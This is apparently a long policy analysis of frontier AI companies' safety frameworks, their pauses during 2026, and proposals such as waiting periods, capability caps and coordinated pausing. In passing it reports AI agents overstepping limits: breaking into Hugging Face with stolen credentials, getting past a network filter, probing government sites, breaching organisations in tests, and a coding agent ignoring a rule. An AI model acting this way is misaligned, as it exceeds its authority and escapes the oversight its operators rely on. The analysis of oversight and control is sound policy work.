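| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: like a skilled assistant for every researcher. Critical: full automation, or five times the 2024 pace | High: strong security. Critical: safeguards during development | Leadership, advised by an internal safety group, with board oversight | May lower safeguards after confirming the rival's conduct |
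| Google DeepMind, 2025 | AI helps double the pace of progress, or could replace any AI research team | Safety case before large-scale internal use | Internal governance bodies | Adoption of some safeguards may depend on others |

All three companies set a separate threshold for the dangers of research automation. In each, the people with the authority to declare that a threshold has been reached would also lose time by declaring it. None promised to keep every safeguard regardless of what its rivals did.

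### How Anthropic came to declare its threshold met

Anthropic's threshold is the first of these that a company has publicly declared met based on its overall pace of research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how this happened. The policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic thinks is not close. The other is for AI to help double the pace at which capabilities improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the baseline pace.

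Anthropic measures the doubling against both the pace of progress it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest long stretch of progress it has seen without such help. AI, rather than more staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. If ordinary progress were 15 points a year on a benchmark index, and the fastest stretch without AI had reached 17, a doubling would require 34 points a year rather than 30.

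Anthropic had clarified in April that it meant the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of its researchers. It described the change as minor, but the choice of measure matters a lot because the fourfold gain its employees reported would have met a test based on productivity.

METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed this threshold, but it agreed with the August Risk Report that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR's figure of 1.97 was just short of a doubling, so the dispute was over a very small difference. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

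Mowshowitz quotes a stronger opinion from Ajeya Cotra of METR. After reading her colleagues' assessment of Anthropic alongside the policy, she thought the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. METR had thought the February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about risk. In August, METR accepted the conclusion and doubted only the claim about the threshold, which suggests that Anthropic's case had improved but the company had moved closer to the threshold.

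On 5 November, the day METR published, McCandlish promised a report in the coming weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy, ETV Bharat reported. Anthropic first disclosed its position in filings for its share sale. In an amendment filed on 2 November, it had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In another, on 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and removed a line stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

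One day earlier, Anthropic had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold but called this judgment uncertain. The system card is compatible with the amendment because it covers one model, while the amendment concerns where Anthropic expects its research to go. The policy allows Anthropic to act on expectations as well as observations.

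Acting on an expected acceleration in research makes sense because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after it has happened. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2 November amendment that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterward. A company that waited for proof would use its newest models for months before its safeguards caught up. But forecasts are harder to check than scores. METR could not publish the forecasts it saw, and Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

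The declaration supports Anthropic's argument that the old pledge discouraged honesty. Within nine months of dropping its promise to pause, the company declared a threshold met based only on expectation, which a company facing an automatic pause would have been slow to do. Other pressures may also explain the declaration, since METR had just published and a company selling shares can face legal trouble for misleading investors. The declaration was also easier to make because it obliged Anthropic to do less.

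Anthropic plans to move toward an "eyes on everything" state at this stage, recording all critical AI development and using AI to look for threats from insiders, including its own AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests for unintended goals in its models, and internal testing that finds more weaknesses in its safeguards than all the outside participants in its bug-bounty programs combined. It will describe its progress in Risk Reports that outsiders review. These measures could catch a dangerous agent and would make the research loop safer, but as Zinner describes them, none limits how much of the next model the current one may build. The company's more demanding proposals are recommendations to the whole industry, and it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

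### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic applied to list its shares on 26 October 2026. In its prospectus, it warned that safety measures could slow the company relative to competitors, the warning Tech Trenches quoted, and that the wider industry might not adopt similar measures. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, this could leave risks that Anthropic's own care might not prevent. Together, these warnings imply that a company that holds back alone could, at worst, fall behind its competitors and still face those risks.

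The prospectus also lists the danger of moving too fast. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning that, with models now contributing to Anthropic's research, AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Anthropic added that a serious accident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports another concern, that models could pass flaws on to the models they help build, where they would be hard to detect or repair.

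Anthropic's description of its business in its S-1 is better evidence of which risks it takes seriously than the filing's risk section, because companies going public list every risk their lawyers can think of. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. He also concludes that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators even if its rivals do not, but will carry out the rest of its proposed slowdown only if the whole industry does. Mowshowitz is a severe critic of the AI race and may put the plan more bluntly than Anthropic would, but his reading fits the policy the company rewrote in February.

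A developer with Anthropic's finances can afford a short delay, but it needs each new generation of models to keep customers paying. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand and made money in the first half of the year, so a pause of a month or two would not threaten its survival. But it has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. NDTV Profit notes that many of these costs are fixed while revenue depends on how much customers use the models, so slow growth could leave the company short of cash.

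Ordinary shareholders will have little power to force Anthropic to go faster. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its investors' returns against its stated mission and the interests of people its work affects. The trust can elect a majority of the board, and a company that the co-founders control will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The decision to use a new model in research or to wait therefore stays mostly with the people who wrote the policy and its exceptions.

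## What companies held back in 2026, and what they kept running

Safety frameworks leave developers a lot of discretion, so what they did when holding back became expensive is better evidence than what they wrote. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped something more than once, without assurance that their rivals would do the same.

A developer can hold back in three ways. It can keep a finished model from customers, which loses sales. It can stop training, which delays the next model. Or it can limit what its own staff and agents do with a model it already has, which takes the newest model out of research. Outsiders can see the first fairly easily but can hardly see the other two.

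| When | Company | What stopped | How long | Reason or preceding event | Who outside could verify it | Rivals meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos models | About four months | Cyber safeguards not ready | Customers, who lacked the model | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 |
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks; one large run until 28 August | Its agents attacked Hugging Face | Only people with inside access | xAI released Grok 4.6 |
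| August | Anthropic | Riskier training environments and outside cyber tests | Several weeks | Its models had breached three organisations | The outside testers, for their part of it | OpenAI prepared GPT-6 Astra for release |
| September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Until OpenAI trusts its added safeguards | An agent got past a network filter | Only people with inside access | Anthropic released Opus 5.5 |
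| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Unauthorised behavior in tests | Customers, who lacked the model | Google launched its Gemini 4 models |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Security and alignment; no incident | Only people with inside access | Google released Gemini 4 Neon |
| Disclosed 30 November | Anthropic | Full internal use of one model | While testing continued | Monitoring and controls needed work | Only people with inside access | Dates too vague to compare |
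| Disclosed 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until misuse filters improve | Filters below the company's standard | Customers, in part | Google kept releasing Gemini 4 models |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days after training | To slow the research loop | Only people with inside access | OpenAI called for limits on superintelligence |

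### Claude Mythos: customers waited and researchers did not

Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February but initially gave access only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. It made the models generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports a long post on X from 21 October in which Amodei listed this decision among nine choices that he said had hurt the company commercially but made AI safer. He wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

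Anthropic's March poll of staff who had used Mythos Preview shows that its researchers did not have to wait for the model. Rivals had no access to it and could not distill it. Anthropic therefore gave up a lead in products but continued its research with its best model. Holding the model back could still have slowed that research later, because the four months of missed sales would have paid for chips.

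In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had first had Mythos about eight months earlier, so it kept Mythos from the public for roughly half the time before a Chinese developer had something similar. This supports Amodei's claim that withholding Mythos had a real cost, though he had a motive to make the cost sound large. He made the claim in reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised the company's response to a backlash over its leaked draft of an AI safety bill.

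Restricting access did not fully contain the model either. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group reached Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

### OpenAI's pauses after its agents broke out

On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed its first pause of the summer. It had suspended internal use of a long-horizon model, one meant to work on its own through tasks with many steps. Such a model is well suited to research, so a company that suspends it gives up some of the advantage that makes racing attractive.

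The next pauses followed a security breach. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In early August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach its framework's Critical level for cyber ability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). Other internal work could presumably continue.

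On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Astra began reaching customers six days later, on 3 September. Unlike Anthropic's handling of Mythos, these measures interrupted model building. But they were short, and OpenAI could still use its existing models for any work that met its controls.

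The September pause went further. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of those models with tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India reported this in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

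Research agents need tools to edit files, run code and launch experiments, so this pause, as worded, should have kept OpenAI's best models out of most automated research while it lasted. Staff could still have asked those models questions without giving them tools, and could have kept using older models as agents.

On 28 September, three days after news of that pause, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had safety concerns. It said it had to balance the model's ability against unauthorised behaviour, KTVU reports. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the release had been planned for October and that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

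A company could decide that a model is too unreliable to release to customers and still let its own staff use it for research. That would be a strange choice in this case, because an agent that exceeds its authority could do more damage with access to the company's training code than in a customer's spreadsheet. If OpenAI counted GPT-6.1 Astra among its most capable models, the wider pause would have kept it from using tools internally too.

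On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. On 31 August, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, though other training could go on.

### What Anthropic announced on 30 November

Amodei's essay of 30 November described four separate measures, which some reports conflated. The six-week delay applies to the training of a future model, and the pause on releases has no fixed length. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) instead opens with a six-week delay to a model's public release.

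Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what people intend. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company used the time to move dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, mostly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. It also began moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders, and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

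The staff transfers may be as large a sacrifice as the delay, because people who used to make models more capable now do other work. The transfers are also harder to fake, since more than a hundred employees know whether their jobs changed.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) cites a note in which Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research continued and would make up for some of the delay, but by no means all of it. Anthropic also kept using Claude, which is helping it write its own replacements for outside software faster.

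How much of its lead a developer loses in a six-week delay depends heavily on this continuing work. In the lead model, a developer is four months ahead of rivals that recover a quarter of the gap each month and otherwise move at their ordinary pace. If all of the leader's progress stopped for six weeks, its lead would shrink to about 1.7 months. If its research only slowed to its rivals' pace, it would keep about 2.8 months, and if its speed-up fell from 2 to 1.5, it would keep about 3.4 months. The delay could therefore shorten the lead by 0.6 to 2.3 months. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei calls the delay very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is right if most progress depends on the next pretraining run, but less so if the company can keep improving its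 current models with more reinforcement learning.

As a second measure, Anthropic delayed "full internal deployment of a frontier model", limiting its use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. In the passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei doesn't name the model or say how long the delay lasted or whether the limited use included research on new models. The delay was Anthropic's most important restraint of the year if that research was excluded, and otherwise a slow rollout to some of its staff.

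Third, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* notes that the company announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay, so customers would have noticed little change so far.

The last measure is the 14-day wait before a new frontier model may be used to make future models more capable. Amodei called the wait an experiment, and it doesn't apply to safety, security or alignment work.

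Together, the last two measures let Anthropic's researchers use a new model long before customers can, because the company's staff don't have to wait for filters against public misuse. A model that had passed Anthropic's internal review could join capabilities research on day 15, while customers waited months for better classifiers. METR's dates show that most of Anthropic's staff had access to earlier models while those models were unreleased.

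### What rivals did during the pauses

Rivals of the companies that held back kept releasing models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, while customers were waiting for Mythos. xAI released Grok 4.6 in August, the month of OpenAI's reinforcement learning pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident behind OpenAI's wider pause and ten days after Amodei's first essay calling on the industry to slow down.

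Google was the busiest developer in the autumn. It released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Coding agents do much of the work in research automation, so Neon may matter as much inside Google as to customers.

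Google must have trained most or all of those models before it could have known about Anthropic's delay, so these launches don't show that Google ignored it. Anthropic first disclosed the delay in its prospectus on 26 October, in a passage about risks to investors, and most people heard of it only from the essay. The delay was half over before Anthropic publicised it, so rivals had little opportunity to match it.

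OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, responded with a statement the same day. They proposed a flexible cap on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, and wrote that OpenAI would rather never build one than lose control of it. They also warned that without common rules, a careful company would lose out to careless ones. Tech Trenches notes that they set no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body. According to the accounts in Tech Trenches and UA.News, the statement announces no delay like Anthropic's.

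Meta, like Anthropic with Mythos, held back a model launch. In *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg said his company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He cited the delay while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that one firm can lead others to slow down by convincingly committing to slow down itself. The events of 2026 have given little support to this finding so far, but they are not a fair test, because no company had committed in advance to a pause that its rivals could observe.

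### How investors reacted

Anthropic's shares rose $14.57, or 15.9 percent, to close at $106.45 on 30 November, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company was in its second week of public trading, and a reader who saw only the headline might conclude that investors reward restraint.

Other events on that day make the conclusion unsafe:

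- MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, added Anthropic after the close, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that the stock had already gained roughly 11 percent on the Friday before the essay, and was up more than 3 percent before Monday's open.
- Several investment banks began covering the company with advice to buy, and set price targets as high as $135. CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) adds that the stock's earlier fall below its $83 offer price had attracted bargain hunters.
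- The market as a whole rose. The Nasdaq Composite gained 1.45 percent and chip stocks went up, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

The market's general rise was too small to explain much of the jump, but the index purchases and new ratings could explain a lot of it. According to CFi.CN, the essay helped by easing some investors' worries about how the company develops its models. The rally also continued without further safety news from the company. Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day* reports a high of $123.20 on 3 December and mentions that the stock is expected to join another index, the Nasdaq-100.

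Investors had also known about the main sacrifice for weeks, since the offering prospectus disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining by more than a month. The share price before the essay should already have reflected most of the delay, and the new information was mainly the January date, the pause on releases and the 14 days. The jump suggests that investors weren't frightened by those additions, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a delay long enough for Anthropic to miss a generation of models.

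### Checking a pause from outside

Tech Trenches makes the most detailed case against trusting the November measures. It objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the start dates, and that Anthropic alone will decide when its security and alignment work is good enough. It reasonably argues that the company did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus confirms the delay, but not that Anthropic would otherwise have started in November or that the extra work needed six weeks.

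The 14-day wait is harder to check because Anthropic itself decides what counts as capabilities research, which has to wait, and what counts as safety research, which does not. Much ordinary work could count as either. For example, an agent that makes a training program more reliable may help both kinds of research. The author compares the rule to the written instructions he gives his coding agents, one of which ignored a rule in capital letters and twice pushed code to a shared repository. He says the essay mentions that an evaluator could judge which kind of research a job belongs to, but not that anyone logs which jobs used the new model.

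Johnson reports that Anthropic has given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, so they could do some of this checking. A short statement from one of them, confirming when pretraining began and which jobs ran on the new model in its first two weeks, would answer much of the criticism. Anthropic would lose little by allowing this if it was keeping its rule.

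The blogger also objects to the timing. He lists years of warnings about dangerous AI, going back to OpenAI's 2019 decision not to release GPT-2 in full, and notes that those in 2026 came close to product launches or fundraising. He admits he cannot prove anyone planned this. Frontier developers launch products and raise money so often that many warnings would fall near a launch or funding round by chance. The prospectus also weakens his suspicion, because Anthropic described the delay to investors as a risk before describing it to the public as a safety measure.

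### How much restraint this was

These cases count against the simplest prediction from the prisoner's dilemma, that no company will slow down without assurance about its rivals. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run and moved more than a hundred people off other work, although no incident had forced it to postpone the run. This was more than its own policy required, because since February the policy had included no promise to pause unless the company had a significant lead, and Amodei says such leads are rare.

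But the cases fit that prediction better when a pause would have taken a powerful model out of research. Mythos helped Anthropic's researchers throughout the four months that customers waited. The clearest limits on internal use came from OpenAI, and the broadest followed incidents in which its own agents had got out of control. Companies are more willing to stop when they think the danger falls on them, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where racing can ruin the company doing it. A company that believes its monitoring works would feel much less pressure to stop.

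Amodei wants Congress to require the whole industry to wait 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic's own rule requires 14. The gap gives a rough idea of the effect of competition. Reuters, in a report that BNN Bloomberg carried, connected it to pressure from investors to release models that keep a company competitive. The rule is new, and Amodei said he may lengthen the wait, so some of the gap may be caution about an untested procedure. Still, he could have started at 60 days if he thought Anthropic could wait that long without its competitors doing the same.

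Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's record mixed. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes constrained by circumstances that outsiders can't see. The year's evidence supports him. Developers showed that they would voluntarily give up months of sales and a few weeks of training. None has shown publicly that it would keep its best working model out of research for months while a rival used its best model. Amodei has not offered to do this, and he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

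## Agreements among developers: waiting periods, capability limits and checks

Since July 2026, employees of frontier developers have publicly asked for a way to slow down together. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 of them wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and several senior people at Google.

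### What the appeals show

The letter is strong evidence about incentives because its signatories are the people who would feel the pressure it describes. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a comment that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally.

The signatures are much weaker evidence about what the companies will do. Signing required little sacrifice and committed no employer to anything. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, so a person could sign and still oppose every actual proposal to slow down. They also want different things. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes two of them. The policy writer Dean Ball has in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. Drake Thomas of Anthropic thinks there is something like a 40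 percent chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, and he wants time to build up independent auditing and much better ways of looking inside models.

Public statements can still change behavior in a stag hunt, where each company would hold back if it expected the others to, but not in a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example with a 20 percent chance of doom, a developer should limit internal use once it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to do so. A letter signed by the rival's chief scientist might raise that estimate. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, said he signed the letter because it helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary.

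Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz also quotes, doesn't think companies should wait for coordination. He argues that AI development is now so dangerous that the companies are not in a prisoner's dilemma, and that if one stopped, the others would find it easier to stop too. Irving says this conclusion depends on how great the danger is. Mowshowitz disagreed with him in August, but much less confidently than two weeks earlier.

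Amodei made his own appeal in September in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps that he restates in his November essay. First, companies would take in embedded evaluators, outside experts with access like an employee's. Second, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI. Third, the United States would seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed to taking in evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Evaluators reduce a company's secrecy somewhat but take up very little research time, so this commitment doesn't show that Anthropic would accept a slower pace alone.

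### How a waiting period works

Amodei's more specific proposal, in the November essay, is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days. It would work the same way whether companies agreed on it or Congress required it:

1. A developer finishes training a model that advances the frontier, and the clock starts.
2. Until the period ends, nobody at the company may use that model for research meant to make future models more capable.
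3. In the meantime, staff can test the model and use it for safety, security and alignment work. The previous model, which has finished its own wait, continues to do capabilities research.
4. When the period ends, the new model takes over that research. Any model it helps to build then has to wait in turn.

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. According to The Straits Times, he thinks AI can't yet build its successors without people but could become capable of it "in the near future".

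The end of training is a vague starting point for a waiting period. Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and often continue with reinforcement learning long after pretraining ends. A company could say that training had finished at an early checkpoint, wait out the period, and then use a much better version.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a more detailed design, which deals with this by starting the waiting period when the developer files a checkpoint's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short code computed from the exact weights, and it doesn't reveal them to the auditor. Changing a single weight changes the code, so the developer can't later swap in another model. The wait would initially be 10 days and could rise to 90, because some problems, such as those of agents working in swarms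 or over long periods, take longer to find.

Amodei's rule blocks only capabilities research, while annawang's blocks every internal use except safety testing. The stricter rule is easier to verify because an auditor only has to check whether anyone used the model, not what they used it for. But it also prevents engineers from using the new model to fix security holes during the wait. To reduce this drawback, annawang would let the auditor release one named checkpoint early in an emergency, for example to counter a harmful model that is already causing damage.

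Neither design stops the company from continuing to train. annawang considered having the wait also block training of the next checkpoint, but rejected this because it would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

### How much time it would buy

In the September essay, Amodei argued that if pacing gave "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities, the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall greatly. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested his November proposal against that goal in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). They used the latest AI takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait like Anthropic's delayed it by 37. The delays are short because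 research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

An example with invented numbers, not taken from the AI Futures Project, shows why. Suppose AI makes capability progress twice as fast as it would be without AI. If the pace without AI is 1, AI adds another 1, for a total speed-up of 2. Suppose also that the added part doubles every 150 days as models improve. A developer that must use a model 60 days older than its newest gets only what AI added 60 days ago, which is 2^(−60/150), or about 0.76, so its speed-up falls from 2 to about 1.76. With a 14-day wait, it falls only to about 1.94. The table gives the speed-up for other waits and rates of improvement.

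| Length of wait | AI's part doubles every 75 days | Every 150 days | Every 300 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.88 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 60 days | 1.57 | 1.76 | 1.87 |
| 90 days | 1.44 | 1.66 | 1.81 |
| 270 days | 1.08 | 1.29 | 1.54 |

A waiting period of a given length slows research more when models are improving faster, which is useful in a rule meant to stop a runaway feedback loop.

A 60-day wait can cause a delay of 126 days because every generation of models has to wait. Suppose the old model makes research twice as fast and the new one makes it three times as fast. During a 60-day wait, the company gets 120 days' worth of research done instead of 180. With the new model, the company makes up the missing 60 in 20 days, so the next generation arrives 20 days late. Six such delays would add up to 120 days.

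Longer waits cause less delay per day of waiting. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by about 2.6 days, and each day of a 60-day wait by 2.1. Even if the rate stayed at 2.1, a delay of one year would require a wait of almost six months. *How to pace the US frontier*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, proposes a longer wait, under which companies would do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. In the example above, this would reduce the speed-up from 2 to about 1.3.

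The results depend on the takeoff model's assumptions, some of which *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) describes. The model assumes that computing power grows by about 180 percent a year, however fast AI improves. It also assumes that AI's research taste, its judgment about which experiments are worth running and what their results mean, improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. On a bell curve, that is the distance between an average researcher and about the best in 700. With these assumptions, the AI Futures Project's median date for AI that outperforms the top human experts is July 2027.

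ronbodkin thinks this is too fast for one part of research taste, the ability to tell whether a better test score means a better model in real use. AI can practise predicting whether a small experiment will work at full scale, because the full-scale run supplies the answer. Real usefulness has no such quick answer. If this ability improves by only half a standard deviation a year, the date in ronbodkin's version of the model moves from June 2027 to February 2029. This one assumption shifts the date by 20 months, roughly five times as much as the 60-day wait does.

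Other writers also doubt the early dates. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at a little under 50 percent. Naam's figures on real tasks inside the companies also point to later dates. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, accept that AI research is rapidly becoming automated but find it less clear how much this speeds up capabilities. If they are right, it isn't obvious whether the wait would gain more or less than 126 days. With slower improvement, a developer gives up less in each wait, as the table shows, but there is also more time for the waits to add up.

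Gould and Bostock measure only the delay to superintelligence, but waiting has other benefits. It gives testers time to find hidden flaws in a model before it can pass them to its successor, which would be worthwhile even if superintelligence arrived no later. A few weeks can also help with security. Amodei says that the delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

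The lead model from earlier gives a rough estimate of how far a company would fall behind if it alone adopted a waiting period. Suppose its rivals have a speed-up of 2, and a company that is behind recovers a quarter of the gap each month. With a 60-day wait, the company would fall about one month behind and stay there, while a 14-day wait would put it about a week behind. If it recovered only 5 percent of the gap each month, the 60-day wait would put it almost five months behind.

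### Limits on capability

Under a capability threshold, developers would agree not to build models beyond a set level of ability until they had met some condition, such as a safety review, whereas a waiting period depends on when a model finished training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed capability thresholds on 22 November. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman suggested their flexible cap on superintelligence. That cap is far above today's models and, as reported, would limit the final system but leave developers free to automate their research at full speed until they reached it.

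A cap on the ability of the models that do the research would take effect much sooner than a waiting period. The AI Futures Project describes a cap that could rise over time. If it rose by 15 points a year on a general index of AI ability, about Anthropic's estimated pace before October 2025, the research models would improve at that pace however good the newest model became. Under a waiting period, they would improve as fast as the newest models, but a fixed time later.

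The cap's main weakness is that it needs a reliable measure of capability. The AI Futures Project suggests using the Epoch Capabilities Index, adding some private benchmarks that developers can't train for, and letting outside groups test internal models. But the index's margin of error would let a company near the cap reasonably claim to be on either side of it. A general index also misses models that specialise, as Anthropic's Model 2 may have done. A developer could stay under the cap with a model that was excellent at AI research but weak at most other things.

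Measuring how far a model is above human ability would be harder still, because someone has to write tasks that the model might fail and be able to tell when it does. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that METR already cannot measure how long the best models can work on their own.

Mowshowitz would rather have developers write a safety case before they go further, though he admits this is harder to implement. He also likes the idea of a minimum share of computing power for safety research, but sees obvious problems in defining what counts.

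### Coordinated pausing and antitrust law

The idea of a joint pause is older than either of these limits. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed what developers should do when a test finds that a model has dangerous abilities. The model's developer would stop training it, hold back similar models, restrict access to any it had already released, and stop publishing related research. Other developers would hear of the failed test and do the same with their own similar models. During the pause, the first developer would contain the model, find out why it failed and make it safer. Developers would resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

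The proposal has four versions. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure holds developers to it. In the other three, developers sign an agreement, or they hire a single auditor to test everyone's models, or the law requires them to test and pause.

Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that developers of advanced AI should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the scheme leaves its most difficult details open, including how badly a model has to do to fail and which models count as similar. Alaga and Schuett were also unsure whether developers should stop doing related research or only stop publishing it. This detail matters most for automated research, because a company that stopped publishing but continued its research in private would give up very little, and its rivals would find it harder to catch up.

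The scheme also gives developers a reason not to test for danger, since a failed test stops their own work. Alaga and Schuett expect some companies to skip the tests because they take time.

Alaga and Schuett single out antitrust law as the legal obstacle. It forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they make or sell, and an agreement to delay models looks a lot like this. Good intentions may not protect the companies. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Alaga and Schuett suggest that a third party, such as an auditor, could pass on the news of a failed test and avoid some of the problem. This would help if the auditor only reported facts and each company then decided for itself, but less if the companies had agreed in advance to stop after a failed test, because American courts can treat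 companies that coordinate through a go-between as having made an agreement with each other.

Hammond proposes an agreement modelled on section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which allows the US government to sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives them some protection from antitrust claims. An industry group would share safety practices, pay for independent testing, monitor internal use and enforce a procedure for joint delays. He thinks there is too little time for anything more ambitious, and he leaves the question of China for later.

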